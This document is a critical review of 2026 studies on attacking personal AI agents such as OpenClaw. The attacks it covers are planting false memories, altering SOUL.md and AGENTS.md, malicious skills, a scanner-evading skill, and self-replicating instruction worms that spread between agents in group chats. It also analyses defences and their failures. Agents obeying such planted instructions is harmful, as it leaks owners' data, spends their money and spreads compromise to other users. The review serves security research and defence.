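Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) report the best measurements in *Your Agent, Their Asset*. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with access to a real Gmail account, local files and the payment service Stripe in test mode. They wrote 12 harmful scenarios, such as sending out a passport scan or refunding all recent customers. They tested 88 cases five times on each of four backend models, for a total of 1,760 trials. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

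Most attacks took place over two sessions. In one, the researchers had the agent record in MEMORY.md that its owner regularly issued a batch of refunds. They later requested the usual refunds, and the agent paid them without asking. In another, they saved an attacker's web address in USER.md as the owner's backup location, and the agent later sent account keys there.

Without any planted text, the agent carried out the harmful request in 24.6 per cent of trials on average. The average rose to 74.4 per cent with planted memories, 64.3 per cent with changes to files such as SOUL.md and USER.md, and 68.3 per cent with malicious skills.

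Wang and colleagues also measured how often the agent acted once the text or code was in place. For the long-lived files, they inserted the text themselves. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent then took the harmful action.

| Where the planted material was | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (baseline) | 26.7 | 36.7 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
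| MEMORY.md | 98.3 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Earlier in the same conversation | 80.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 40.0 |
| SOUL.md, USER.md and similar files | 93.1 | 91.5 | 76.2 | 60.8 |
| Text of SKILL.md | 75.0 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 3.3 |
| Script in a skill | 100.0 | 98.6 | 77.1 | 100.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 almost never followed a harmful instruction in the text of a skill, but it acted on a false memory in 80 per cent of trials. It was twice as likely to act on text in MEMORY.md as on text from earlier in the same conversation. The wording differed between the tests, so location may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that a model gives more weight to text in its own memory.

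The chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish is

P(harm) = P(saved) × P(acted | saved)

GPT-5.4 accepted 96.2 per cent of the changes to SOUL.md, USER.md and similar files. When the researchers put changes in the files themselves, it acted on 76.2 per cent of them. Together, these rates would give a success rate of about 73 per cent for full attacks, but the measured rate was 63.1 per cent, possibly because the agent toned down some instructions when it saved them in its own words.

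Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is in the agent's design, not in particular models. This is largely right for scripts, which most models ran without reading, but the choice of model matters a great deal for planted text. Full attacks through memory succeeded in 89.2 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 44.2 per cent with Opus 4.6.

The researchers sent their instructions to the agent over Telegram, as its user would, and installed the malicious skills themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a stranger could plant the text. A real attacker would first need access to such a channel, an injection that works, or an owner who installs the skill.

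### Asking the owner before saving

Wang and colleagues tested several defences, most of them only on Sonnet 4.5. The most effective was a skill with a safety checklist for the agent to go through before any serious action. Loading it at the start of each session cut the success rate of memory attacks from 89.2 to 17.5 per cent. When the skill was only present in the workspace, the agent didn't open it, and the rate was 71.7 per cent. Malicious skills succeeded in 63.8 per cent of trials even with the checklist loaded, because it can't help with a script the model never reads.

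Wang and colleagues also added a rule to AGENTS.md that the agent must show any lasting change to its files and wait for approval. Averaged over all four models, the share of malicious changes that the agent saved fell from 87.0 to 5.0 per cent. The share of harmless changes that it saved also fell, from 100 per cent to between 0.5 and 13.2 per cent, depending on the model. They interpret this as a basic conflict between safety and an agent's ability to learn.

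That conclusion is too strong, because the rule told the agent to wait for approval, and the experiment counted waiting as blocking the change. An owner who wants the agent to remember her friend's new address can reply "yes", though the experiment doesn't report what happened after such a reply. The drawback is an extra question each time, and people who get many such questions may stop reading them, as O'Reilly warned about confirmation prompts. The rule also gives little protection if the attacker controls the channel the agent uses to ask for approval, as in Zenity's demonstration.

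### Changes by OpenClaw

None of these five publications reports a change that OpenClaw made in response. Liu and colleagues write that they sent their findings and test skills to the developers, but mention no reply. Most of these attacks used only actions the agent was allowed to take, so they would not count as vulnerabilities under OpenClaw's policy on security reports. Zenity's attack is harder to classify because the agent itself changed the allowlist.

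OpenClaw fixed a different injection problem that spring. According to The Hacker News' *New Attacks Trick OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the security company Imperva found that OpenClaw put location labels, contact names and other details from contact cards into the main text of the prompt. Version 2026.4.23 moved them to a separate channel for untrusted data. This makes it harder for a stranger's text to pass as an instruction when it arrives, but does not affect text the agent has already saved. OpenClaw later documented a record of the latest write to a memory file and a way to quarantine the file, which addresses part of the problem MITRE had described in February.

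## March to May 2026: experiments with self-spreading instructions

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) described Morris II, an email that made an AI email assistant disclose confidential data and copy the email's instructions into the messages it wrote. The instructions could spread because each recipient's assistant stored incoming mail and later retrieved it when drafting replies.

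Morris II ran on assistants built for the experiment and never changed their standing instructions. In 2026, researchers tested self-spreading instructions on harnesses that people already used. In AgentWorm, an experiment on an unmodified copy of OpenClaw, the instruction persisted in the agent's AGENTS.md file and could make the agent use any of its tools. Zhang and colleagues call it the first self-replicating worm shown against a production-scale agent framework. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a January 2026 survey, lists an earlier demonstration that also went beyond email, AgentHopper, which spread between AI coding assistants through git repositories, where programmers keep shared code.

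The AgentWorm tests and a second study, on three anonymised harnesses, took place in isolated environments with agents that belonged to the researchers.

### The AgentWorm cycle

Suppose Ben's agent already carries the instruction and is in the neighbours' group with Ana's agent. In the persistence phase, Ben's agent suggests some setup steps and asks Ana's agent to add them to its AGENTS.md. If Ana's backend model treats the request as routine administration, it adds a step to carry out at the start of every session and a rule for group chats.

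In the execution phase, at the next session, OpenClaw loads AGENTS.md and the agent carries out the startup step with its own tools. In the propagation phase, the group rule makes the agent pass the instruction on whenever it replies or shows a tool's result in a shared channel. When a new neighbour joins and her agent says hello, Ana's agent welcomes it with the same setup steps, without any further action by Ben or the original attacker.

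The two additions work independently, so an agent that refuses the startup step can still obey the group rule. Zhang and colleagues call such an agent an asymptomatic carrier.

The infected agent can pass the instruction on by three routes:

- **Web page:** it posts a link to a page the attacker controls, and the other agent fetches the setup steps from there.
- **Skill:** it recommends a malicious skill on ClawHub, whose setup directions tell the other agent to change AGENTS.md.
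- **Direct message:** it copies the steps from its own file into the chat, then asks the other agent to show the changed file so that it can correct any mistakes.

When the instructions are on a web page or in a skill, every victim receives an exact copy from one place. The copying is reliable, but removing the page or the listing stops new infections. Instructions spread by direct message have no central source to remove, but a language model has to reproduce the text at every hop and may change it.

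Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of startup step. One collected details about the computer, another wasted computing power and model tokens, and a third fetched further orders from the attacker's web address. The third lets the attacker change what infected agents do without reinfecting them.

In one published trace of the direct-message route, an agent changed its AGENTS.md 25 seconds after the request arrived. A minute and a half later it sent the instruction to a newcomer.

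### The 2,250 trials

Zhang and colleagues ran several copies of OpenClaw 2026.3.12 on one physical computer. The copies had separate files and could communicate only through a relay that imitated a chat channel. The researchers used five backend models. Four were among the ten that OpenClaw users ran most through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. They included the fifth, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, to test whether a model with different safety training would behave differently.

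The researchers tested all nine combinations of three routes and three startup steps. They ran 50 trials of each combination on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials, and reset the whole environment before each one.

The researchers infected the first agent themselves, and prepared the web pages and installed the skill packages in advance. The agents then acted without further intervention. The infected agent could make up to three attempts to persuade its target, each lasting up to eight conversational turns. Persuasion could therefore take as many as 24 turns, although the paper describes an infection started by a single message.

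A trial counted as a success only if all three phases worked. The researchers checked AGENTS.md for key terms from the instruction. They then restarted the session and looked for a marker file left by the startup step. Finally, they gave the agent an ordinary request in a new channel and checked whether its reply contained the instruction.

The table shows the attack success rate in per cent. The first-attempt column covers all routes together.

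| Backend model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes | First attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66 | 91 | 96 | 84 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73 | 89 | 71 | 78 | 54 |
| GLM-5 | 39 | 90 | 39 | 56 | 48 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42 | 87 | 39 | 56 | 46 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37 | 53 | 31 | 40 | 22 |
| All models | 51 | 82 | 55 | 63 | |

An earlier version of the paper, called *ClawWorm*, gives a rate of 64.5 per cent from 1,800 trials on four models. The figures differ only because the later version added Nemotron.

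GLM-5 and Nemotron resisted most attacks delivered through web pages and direct messages, but almost none delivered through skills. This fits the way OpenClaw presents skills to the model, as guidance the owner chose to install. The 82 per cent figure applies to a skill already on the computer, so it doesn't account for the chance that ClawHub's scans would have caught it or that an agent would have declined to install it.

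In Zhang and colleagues' results, the success rate varied with what the startup step did, which contradicts their conclusion that success depended entirely on the route. Across all models, the attack succeeded in 69 per cent of trials when the step collected details about the computer, 62 per cent when it wasted resources and 57 per cent when it fetched orders. For GLM-5 and direct messages, the rate was 62 per cent for collecting details and only 16 per cent for fetching orders, so the content of the request evidently affected how some models responded.

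The choice of models matters more, because the 63 per cent is an equally weighted average over five models, none of them a Claude, GPT or Gemini model. The experiments on stored instructions had shown how much models can differ, so the average can't be used as an estimate for OpenClaw users in general.

### What retries added

Further attempts raised the success rate for every model, by 24 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 8 for GLM-5. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the conversation wearing down the models' safety training.

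Simple repetition would also raise the rate. If each attempt had an independent 54 per cent chance of success, as DeepSeek's first attempts did, three attempts would succeed in

1 − (1 − 0.54)³ = 0.90

or 90 per cent of trials. The measured rate was 78 per cent. For GLM-5 the same calculation gives 86 per cent, against a measured 56. The models therefore gave way less often than they would have if each attempt were a fresh roll of the dice. The numbers don't show that a model became easier to persuade the longer the conversation went on, and GLM-5 mostly stuck to its refusals. Persistence still pays for the attacker, because an infected agent can keep asking at almost no cost.

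### Agents that spread the instruction without running it

Kimi-K2.5 had the lowest overall rate, but it spread the instruction more readily than that rate suggests. It saved the instruction in 65 per cent of trials and passed it on in 55 per cent, but carried out the startup step in only 48 per cent. It often refused to run the command in a new session, even though it had saved that command earlier.

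That refusal would benefit the agent's owner, but not necessarily her contacts. Her agent would do nothing suspicious on her computer while still offering the instruction to other agents, some of which might run a model that obeys it. A trial listed as failed in the table can therefore still include a successful hop.

### Restarts and chains of infection

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues restarted 90 infected agents five times each. The instruction was still in AGENTS.md every time, and the agents repeated the startup step after 78 to 90 per cent of the restarts, depending on the route. They call this a permanent backdoor, which fairly describes how the agents behaved when left alone, but the test had no owner reading the file or restoring an older copy.

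Another 90 tests measured how far the instruction travelled, up to a limit of five hops. The average chain was 4.8 hops for skills (96 per cent success per hop), 4.1 for web pages (86 per cent) and 3.0 for direct messages (74 per cent).

The limit makes the averages for skills and web pages too low. If the rates are successful hops divided by attempted hops, about 24 of the 30 skill chains and 10 of the 30 web-page chains were still going when the test stopped. Almost no direct-message chains got that far. As each model rewrote the message, an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer, and the directions for changing the file became vaguer.

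This loss does not always happen. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reports a test of Morris II over 20 hops. The share of attempts in which the email both copied itself and did its harm stayed near 100 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64 per cent with Gemini 1.5 Pro. An email assistant that quotes earlier mail may preserve the wording better than an agent chatting in a group.

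Zhang and colleagues don't say which model they used in the restart and chain tests. They probably used MiniMax-M2.5, their default, which was also the easiest to infect. Chains through more resistant models would be shorter.

### The projection for 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how far the instruction might spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They used a standard model for diseases that people can catch more than once. In each cycle, an infected agent contacts *k* others and infects a share *a* (the attack success rate) of those that don't yet carry the instruction. Owners clean a share *c* of the infected agents, which can then catch the instruction again.

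The model converts both processes to continuous rates. The rate of spread is *b* = ln(1 + *ka*) and the rate of cleanup is *g* = −ln(1 − *c*). The outbreak levels off when new infections and cleanups balance, at which point the infected share is

*I* = 1 − *g* / *b*

For Kimi-K2.5, Zhang and colleagues assume five contacts per cycle and use the measured success rate of 40 per cent. An infected agent then produces 5 × 0.40 = 2 new carriers per cycle at the start, so one carrier becomes three, and *b* = ln 3 = 1.10. If owners clean 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle, *g* = −ln 0.95 = 0.051. The result is

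*I* = 1 − 0.051 / 1.10 = 0.95

so about 95 per cent of agents are infected in the long run. If owners clean half the infected agents in every cycle, *g* rises to 0.69 and the infected share falls to 37 per cent. For MiniMax-M2.5 it would still be 58 per cent.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the inputs. The table repeats the calculation for Kimi-K2.5 with different ones.

| Contacts per cycle | Success rate | Infected with 5% cleanup | Infected with 50% cleanup |
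|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40%, as in the paper | 95% | 37% |
| 5 | 55%, the share of trials in which the agent passed the instruction on | 96% | 48% |
| 5 | 22%, the rate for first attempts | 93% | 7% |
| 1 | 40% | 85% | 0% |
| 5 | 4%, a tenth of the laboratory rate | 72% | 0% |
| 1 | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The 55 per cent row raises the paper's projection, which is too low because it uses the success rate for all three phases, even though an agent can spread the instruction without carrying out the startup step. The 22 per cent row lowers the projection, because the laboratory rate allows for three attempts on every contact and agents in a busy group may not get that many.

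If 5 per cent of infected agents are cleaned up each cycle, even a success rate of 4 per cent leads to a large outbreak, because an agent stays infected for an average of 20 cycles and has plenty of time to infect others. The speed of cleanup is one of the most important inputs, but nobody measured it. The paper also does not specify how long a cycle lasts, so the average infection could last less than a day if a cycle is an hour, or more than four months if it is a week.

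Zhang and colleagues' curves show the outbreak dying out with one contact per cycle, their average success rate of 63 per cent and 50 per cent cleanup. This contradicts their conclusion that more frequent cleanup can't prevent a large outbreak by itself.

### Contacts, exposure and owners

The model gives every agent the same number of contacts, drawn from the whole population. Real contacts are much less even. An agent that talks only to its owner has none. If Ana's agent is in one group with five neighbours, it meets the same five agents every day. Once they are all infected, the instruction can leave the group only through an agent that also belongs to another one. A few agents in many large groups could offset this limit on spread by linking people who otherwise have no contact.

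Uneven contacts can therefore help an outbreak as well as hinder it. Matsuoka gives an example with two classes of agents, neither of which could sustain an outbreak alone. Infections passing back and forth between the classes raise the overall growth factor to 1.092, just above the threshold of 1.

The model also assumes that all 40,000 agents are equally exposed. In the experiment, messages reached the agents through OpenClaw's command line, so they probably bypassed the gateway's checks on groups, senders and mentions. On Ana's laptop, a message from an unknown agent would first have to pass those checks. A carrier can mention Ana's agent, but it can't add itself to her allowlist. The message could still reach her model as background to a later request, as Ben's remark about the tables did, though nobody has measured whether AgentWorm would succeed that way.

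The model includes little of what owners might do. Agents are cleaned at a fixed rate, but a cleaned agent is immediately as vulnerable as before. An owner who finds strange instructions in AGENTS.md might change her settings or warn the group, and other people in the chat might ask why an agent keeps telling newcomers to edit a file. ClawHub could delete the skill, and a hosting company could take down the web page. Either step would stop new infections by that route across the whole network at once.

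Zhang and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They expect slower spread and lower success per hop in real channels, where other messages compete for the model's attention and people may intervene. They also used fixed wording for the attacks and didn't test which parts of it mattered, so a different attacker might do better or worse.

AgentWorm shows that OpenClaw had all the parts needed for a self-spreading instruction and that several widely used models would follow one. The 95 per cent figure has much less support because it combines a measured success rate with guesses at the number of contacts and the speed of cleanup.

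Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to OpenClaw's developers before submitting the paper and withheld key parts of the instruction. They don't say how the developers responded.

### The test on Hermes Agent

To test whether the problem was specific to OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on Hermes Agent, a harness from the AI company Nous Research. Hermes also uses SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md, and can install skills from ClawHub.

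Hermes differs from OpenClaw in two ways that made the attack harder. When a user installs a skill, Hermes checks it with a scanner of more than 65 rules, which blocked the original attack every time. Hermes also loads the full text of a skill only when the model requests it, so a startup step does not run automatically.

The researchers adapted the skill so that it passed the scanner and took effect during a relevant conversation. The adapted attack succeeded in 34 of 60 trials with MiniMax-M2.5 (57 per cent), compared with 91 per cent for skills on OpenClaw with the same model. The part of the instruction that made agents spread it was ordinary language, and the scanner never flagged it.

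A successful infection could also be worse in Hermes, which keeps one SOUL.md for the whole computer. A change to that file affects every session.

The researchers left out the web-page route because Hermes blocks addresses on private networks, where they had put their test pages. This restriction protects against a different kind of attack and doesn't show that Hermes would block a malicious page on the public internet.

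Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability comes from the design pattern and not from one program. The Hermes result supports this only modestly, because Hermes is similar enough to OpenClaw to have its own tool for importing an OpenClaw setup, and the test used only the most compliant of the five models. The result also shows that design choices matter, since a scanner and later loading of skills reduced the success rate by about a third, even against an attacker who had adapted to them.

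### Instructions in scheduled files

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) looked for the same weakness in three open-source harnesses, which they call Frameworks A, B and C. They mention OpenClaw as typical of such programs but don't say whether it is one of the three.

They began with a tool that reads a harness's source code and traces which stored text later reaches the model. It found 31 places where an agent could write text that would come back to the model. The text became part of the user's turn in 26 of these places and part of the standing instructions in the other five.

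Zha and Wang found that models followed planted text more often when it appeared in the user's turn than in the standing instructions. This is surprising, because companies train models to give standing instructions more weight. They suggest that a model treats the user's turn as something to do now and the standing instructions as background, and that the user's turn also comes right before the model's answer. They give no numbers, describing compliance only as "high" in the user's turn and "lower" in the standing instructions. AgentWorm's results for AGENTS.md show that planted standing instructions can also be very effective.

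The finding led them to scheduled files, the equivalent of OpenClaw's HEARTBEAT.md. Suppose Ana's agent reads a message and follows its instruction to add an item to the agent's checklist for scheduled turns. At the next heartbeat, the harness gives the model the checklist as a task. The agent carries out the new item, which includes posting a message in a shared channel. Ben's agent reads that message and adds the item to its own checklist, and the process repeats.

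AgentWorm depends on a new session and some activity in a shared chat. A scheduled file needs neither, because the harness wakes the agent on a schedule, which also determines how fast the file spreads. With OpenClaw's default 30-minute heartbeat, each hop would take up to half an hour. Zha and Wang write that an outbreak could reach every connected agent within minutes if heartbeats are frequent, but they give no measured times.

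They describe the dangerous pattern as a sequence in which the agent writes an attacker's text to a file, later reads it back into the model's context, and then takes a harmful action. They conclude from this that reading can be more dangerous than writing, and their proposed defence controls when such text may return to the model. The comparison is overstated, because the sequence requires both writing and reading.

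### Text that survives a summary

The direct-message version of AgentWorm weakened as models reworded it. Zha and Wang tried to produce instructions that would still work after rewording. They used one language model to write candidates, a second to summarise and rephrase them as agents do, and a third to judge whether the result would still persist, spread and have its intended effect.

Instructions selected this way kept more of their meaning than ordinary ones, but short summaries still tended to lose the exact wording. Zha and Wang publish neither the instructions nor the size of the improvement, so it is unclear how many hops the method would add. If the improvement is large, an instruction passed on by direct message could travel about as far as one on a web page, and there would be no page to take down.

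### Spread from one harness to another

In all three frameworks, a single message from an ordinary test account started a chain of three hops with no further human action. A fourth chain crossed from one framework to another, and the researchers didn't have to adapt the instruction for each program. The agents only needed a shared messaging channel. A fix by one project would therefore protect its own users but not stop the instruction from spreading among the rest.

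Zha and Wang count each infected agent as a hop, so a three-hop chain contains only two transfers between agents if the attacker's message infected the first one. A chain of three agents is shorter than most of the AgentWorm chains for skills and web pages. Zha and Wang don't report how many chains they started or how many failed.

In one test, an infected agent that could only edit files and send messages passed the instruction to an agent that could also run shell commands. The second agent then carried out the attacker's actions with its own permissions. An owner who gives a group-chat agent few permissions may therefore still be at risk if she has a more powerful agent reading the same channel. In another test, an agent sent out its standing instructions and files from its workspace.

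The attack worked in every test with both backend models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zha and Wang take this as evidence that the weakness lies mainly in the harness rather than the model. Two models are too few for that conclusion, and both are small, older models of the kind that OpenClaw's developers advise against for agents with tools. AgentWorm's success rates ranged from 40 to 84 per cent across five models in the same harness, so the model does matter.

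Zha and Wang notified the maintainers of all three projects before publishing. They withheld the names, versions, file locations and instructions until fixes were available or an agreed date had passed. This protects users, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the experiment or checking whether their own harness is affected. The study is evidence that an instruction can cross between harnesses, but it gives little indication of how often that would happen.

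### The search for a real outbreak

Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and classed Morris II and AgentWorm as controlled demonstrations. Morris II had not shown an uncontrolled outbreak in public email, and AgentWorm had not shown internet-scale spread. The review contains no confirmed case of an injection spreading by itself among real users' agents.

By contrast, researchers have confirmed malicious skills in public marketplaces. One study in Matsuoka's review examined 98,380 skills from two registries and confirmed 157 as malicious. But those skills depended on people or agents installing them, and the study doesn't show that they spread themselves.

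Matsuoka was mainly interested in a more elaborate scenario than a worm, in which many agents carry a dormant instruction until a later signal makes them destroy data, and chose sources for the review that were relevant to it. The review was not an exhaustive search for worms, so it could have missed a small outbreak.

Several real incidents partly resembled a worm. On 5 March, *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) described an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant. A compromised version of Cline's package installed OpenClaw with full access on about 4,000 users' machines before anyone detected it. Lemmer-Webber called this the first real hint of an AI agent worm, but not yet a worm. The package reached users through ordinary software distribution, and her account doesn't describe the new OpenClaw agents infecting others.

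At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a malicious package during a security evaluation that was mistakenly connected to the internet. According to Matsuoka, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An agent created the harmful code, but the package didn't make those systems pass it on.

The variations of Zenity's test posts that appeared on Moltbook resemble a self-spreading instruction more closely, but scripts may have produced them.

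Some reports of "AI worms" concern a different threat. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a program that uses a language model to find and exploit weaknesses in other computers. In 15 runs of one week each on an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them. It ran its model on the machines it had taken over, so no AI company could shut it off. The worm breaks into computers without having to persuade an agent, so it can also infect computers that don't run one. Software updates and stricter network separation would help against it, but they would do little to stop an agent from acting on a malicious message in a group chat.

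A large outbreak like AgentWorm would be hard to miss in groups that include people, because infected agents would keep sending newcomers the same odd setup advice in plain language. The lack of reports up to early August is therefore fairly good evidence that no such outbreak had happened in those groups. It is much weaker evidence about channels that only agents read, especially if the infected agents refused the startup step and gave their owners no reason to open AGENTS.md.

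## April 2026: which settings stop the spread, and who turns them on

OpenClaw already had a setting that stopped AgentWorm. Zhang and colleagues tested three protections against their self-spreading instruction: safety rules written in the agent's own files, limits on shell commands, and the sandbox. They used four of the five backend models from their main experiment, leaving out Nemotron-3-Super. Without protection, the attack succeeded in 65 per cent of trials on these four models. On 27 April they searched GitHub for OpenClaw configurations to see how many owners had turned the protections on.

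### Written rules

An owner can add a safety rule to SOUL.md or AGENTS.md in ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues took their rules from guides and templates that OpenClaw users had published, and tested them at three levels of detail.

The first level required general caution, such as checking with the owner when in doubt and never running commands from untrusted content. The second added that the agent must treat web pages, emails and other people's messages as data, not instructions. The third added that the agent must never change its workspace files because of a channel message, a fetched page or a skill's setup directions. This last rule prohibits almost exactly the method AgentWorm uses. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

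| Route | No rules | General caution | Data, not instructions | Protected files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 54 | 45 | 45 | 25 |
| Skill | 81 | 65 | 75 | 50 |
| Direct message | 59 | 55 | 40 | 35 |
| All routes | 65 | 55 | 53 | 37 |

Each level had 180 trials, so the gap between 55 and 53 per cent is a difference of about three trials, too small to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues try to explain why success through skills rose from 65 to 75 per cent at the second level, but each figure rests on 60 trials, and chance alone could produce the difference. The fall to 37 per cent is too large to be explained by chance.

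Suppose Ana's AGENTS.md contains the most detailed rules, but Ben's agent has still got its setup steps into the file. At the next session, OpenClaw loads the whole file as one piece of text. Nothing in it shows that Ana wrote the paragraph forbidding the agent to act on changes requested by outsiders, while Ben's agent supplied the numbered step to carry out at startup. Zhang and colleagues read the records of failed defences and found that models usually treated both passages as equally authoritative, then followed the numbered step because it was more concrete.

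This explains why an infected agent stays infected, but it explains less well how the instruction got into the file, because at that point the rule was already in place and the setup steps were not. Zhang and colleagues give only overall success rates for these tests, so it is unclear how often the rules failed at the first step.

They conclude that written rules are a useful extra layer but unreliable on their own. The approval rule that Wang and colleagues added to AGENTS.md worked much better. It was simpler to apply because it covered every lasting change, no matter who had asked for it. The Claude, GPT and Gemini models Wang's team used may also follow rules more consistently.

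Even a partial reduction can end an outbreak if carriers meet few agents. A carrier that meets two uninfected agents before its owner removes the instruction produces an average of 2 × 0.65 = 1.3 new carriers without rules, so the outbreak grows. With the most detailed rules, it produces 2 × 0.37 = 0.74, and the outbreak fades. If it meets five agents, however, it produces 1.85 even with those rules, and the outbreak grows. These estimates are probably a little low because they leave out asymptomatic carriers, which spread the instruction without running the startup step.

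### Limits on shell commands

OpenClaw can restrict an agent to an execution allowlist or turn off its shell tool. The allowlist in the test held six harmless commands, such as listing a folder's contents. Either setting blocked all three of AgentWorm's startup steps, so Zhang and colleagues report the two settings together. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each phase of the attack worked.

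| Phase | No limits | Shell limits | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 79 | 75 | 0 |
| Execution | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Propagation | 76 | 70 | 0 |
| All three | 65 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the overall zero for shell limits is misleading, because a trial counted as a failure if the limits blocked even one phase. The instruction itself survived and spread almost as well as before.

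An allowlist for shell commands doesn't stop OpenClaw agents from editing files, because they can do that without the shell. Ana's agent saved the street-party plan with a separate file tool, and it can use the same tool to change AGENTS.md. With shell limits on, her agent could still pass on malicious instructions while showing no signs of infection.

Even the zero result for execution depends on how the researchers built the attack. Zhang and colleagues first say that the startup step fetches further orders with the agent's web tool, so it works even with the shell disabled. In the defence test, however, the step ran a shell command, which the limits blocked. A version that used the web tool would probably have got past them.

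### The sandbox

With the sandbox on, the file tools and the shell both run inside the container. If Ana's agent follows the setup steps, it changes a file in the container, and the AGENTS.md on her laptop doesn't change. The next session starts from the clean file, which has no startup step or group rule. The protection doesn't require the model to recognise the attack, and the result was the same for all four models and all three routes.

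The protection depends on the sandbox's level of access to the agent's workspace. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, in a copy from 2 May, lists three levels. By default, the tools can access only a separate sandbox workspace. With read-only access, the agent can read its real files but loses the tools for changing them. With read and write access, its edits reach the real files, and AgentWorm should be able to persist again. Zhang and colleagues call the protection a structural guarantee, but it can hold only for the first two levels. They also write that changes disappear when the session ends, but by default OpenClaw keeps one container per agent, not one per session.

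A sandbox is also less suited to stopping text that spreads without being saved. In one of their three anonymous frameworks, Zha and Wang found that turning off file writing stopped the instruction from persisting but not from spreading, while turning off messaging did the reverse. Turning off both stopped both but left the agent unable to do its normal work. OpenClaw's list of sandboxed tools covers files, commands and optionally the browser, so a chain letter that an agent repeats in the same conversation might still get out. Zhang and colleagues checked for propagation only in a new channel, after the attack could already have changed AGENTS.md.

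Ana would quickly notice that the sandbox limits what her agent can do. The container has no network connection by default, so any command that downloads something fails. It lacks Node, a program that some skills need to run. It doesn't receive the laptop's environment variables, where skills often look for account keys, so she has to supply the keys separately. When she asks the agent to save the party plan, the file ends up in the sandbox workspace instead of among her documents. She can restore each of these abilities, but an attacker could then use them too. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the sandbox stopped attacks, but not how many ordinary tasks the agent could still finish.

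As a compromise, OpenClaw can sandbox every session except the main one. The neighbours' group would then run in a container, while Ana's private chats would keep full access to her laptop. This setting covers the channel where AgentWorm spreads. However, the heartbeat runs in the main session by default, so an agent that checks an inbox or a forum on a schedule would read strangers' text outside the sandbox. OpenClaw describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary", and tools with elevated permission bypass it.

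### The survey of public configurations

Zhang and colleagues found 104 public OpenClaw configuration files in 88 GitHub repositories. They removed duplicates and files their program could not parse, and none of the remaining 82 had the sandbox turned on.

| Group | Files | Shell limits | Sandbox | Gateway authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
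| Community Docker templates | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| All readable files, including other templates | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

They conclude that owners protect the wrong boundary. That is a little harsh, because gateway authentication prevents the kind of open access that exposed hundreds of agents to strangers in January. But it does nothing against AgentWorm, whose instructions arrive in conversations that have already passed through the gateway.

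The zero for the sandbox may be an undercount. Zhang and colleagues searched for a setting called tools.sandbox, but OpenClaw's documentation from five days later calls the main setting agents.defaults.sandbox. If they searched only for tools.sandbox, they would have missed owners who used the documented name. The name in the paper may be shorthand, since the sandbox evidently worked in their test. Low use is plausible either way, because the sandbox was off by default in May, and a copy of OpenClaw's documentation dated 8 September still lists it as off.

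The count of shell limits may also be too low. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a second file on the owner's computer that can impose stricter rules than the main configuration. An owner would count as having no limits if she set them there, or if she ran the whole program in a virtual machine, which protects the rest of her computer.

The sample is small as well. If none of *n* randomly chosen owners uses the sandbox, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true share is

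1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

This gives 9.7 per cent for the 36 backups, the figure Zhang and colleagues report, and 23 per cent for the 14 active deployments. But the owners had all published their configurations on GitHub, so they were not a random sample. A careful person might avoid publishing such files because they can contain keys. The survey is decent evidence that few people who share their settings used the sandbox, but weak evidence about the tens of thousands of other installations.

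Zhang and colleagues also scanned 393 SOUL.md templates from two community collections and found some security language in 177 (45 per cent), typically a rule against recording account keys. Very few templates had rules protecting the agent's own configuration files, but the paper gives three different figures: fewer than five, fewer than 2 per cent (at most seven), and zero. The scan covered only SOUL.md, however, and a rule about editing files might just as well be in AGENTS.md.

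### Approval prompts

Some owners had tried stricter settings and given up. Zhang and colleagues found 14 GitHub reports from February to April about problems with OpenClaw's system for approving shell commands. One owner, who wrote that approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day, had switched to a looser setting. If each prompt took ten seconds, that would be 120 to 180 prompts a day. Few people would read the hundredth one carefully, and Jamieson O'Reilly had warned about that habit in January. The time estimate comes from one person, and an agent with less to do would need fewer approvals.

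Another owner found that choosing "Always Allow" for a harmless command that prints the user's name made OpenClaw add the whole shell program to the allowlist, so almost any later command could pass. The project's changelog, under *Security/Exec*, lists a fix that saves the command contained in the shell request instead of the shell program.

In a third report, an owner said that setting security to "full" had no effect in version 2026.3.31. Zhang and colleagues list this among the failures that drive people away from security. But the owner was probably trying to stop the approval prompts, because OpenClaw uses "full" in a related setting for a mode that skips approvals. OpenClaw applies the stricter of the two files, which could explain why a permissive value in one of them changed nothing.

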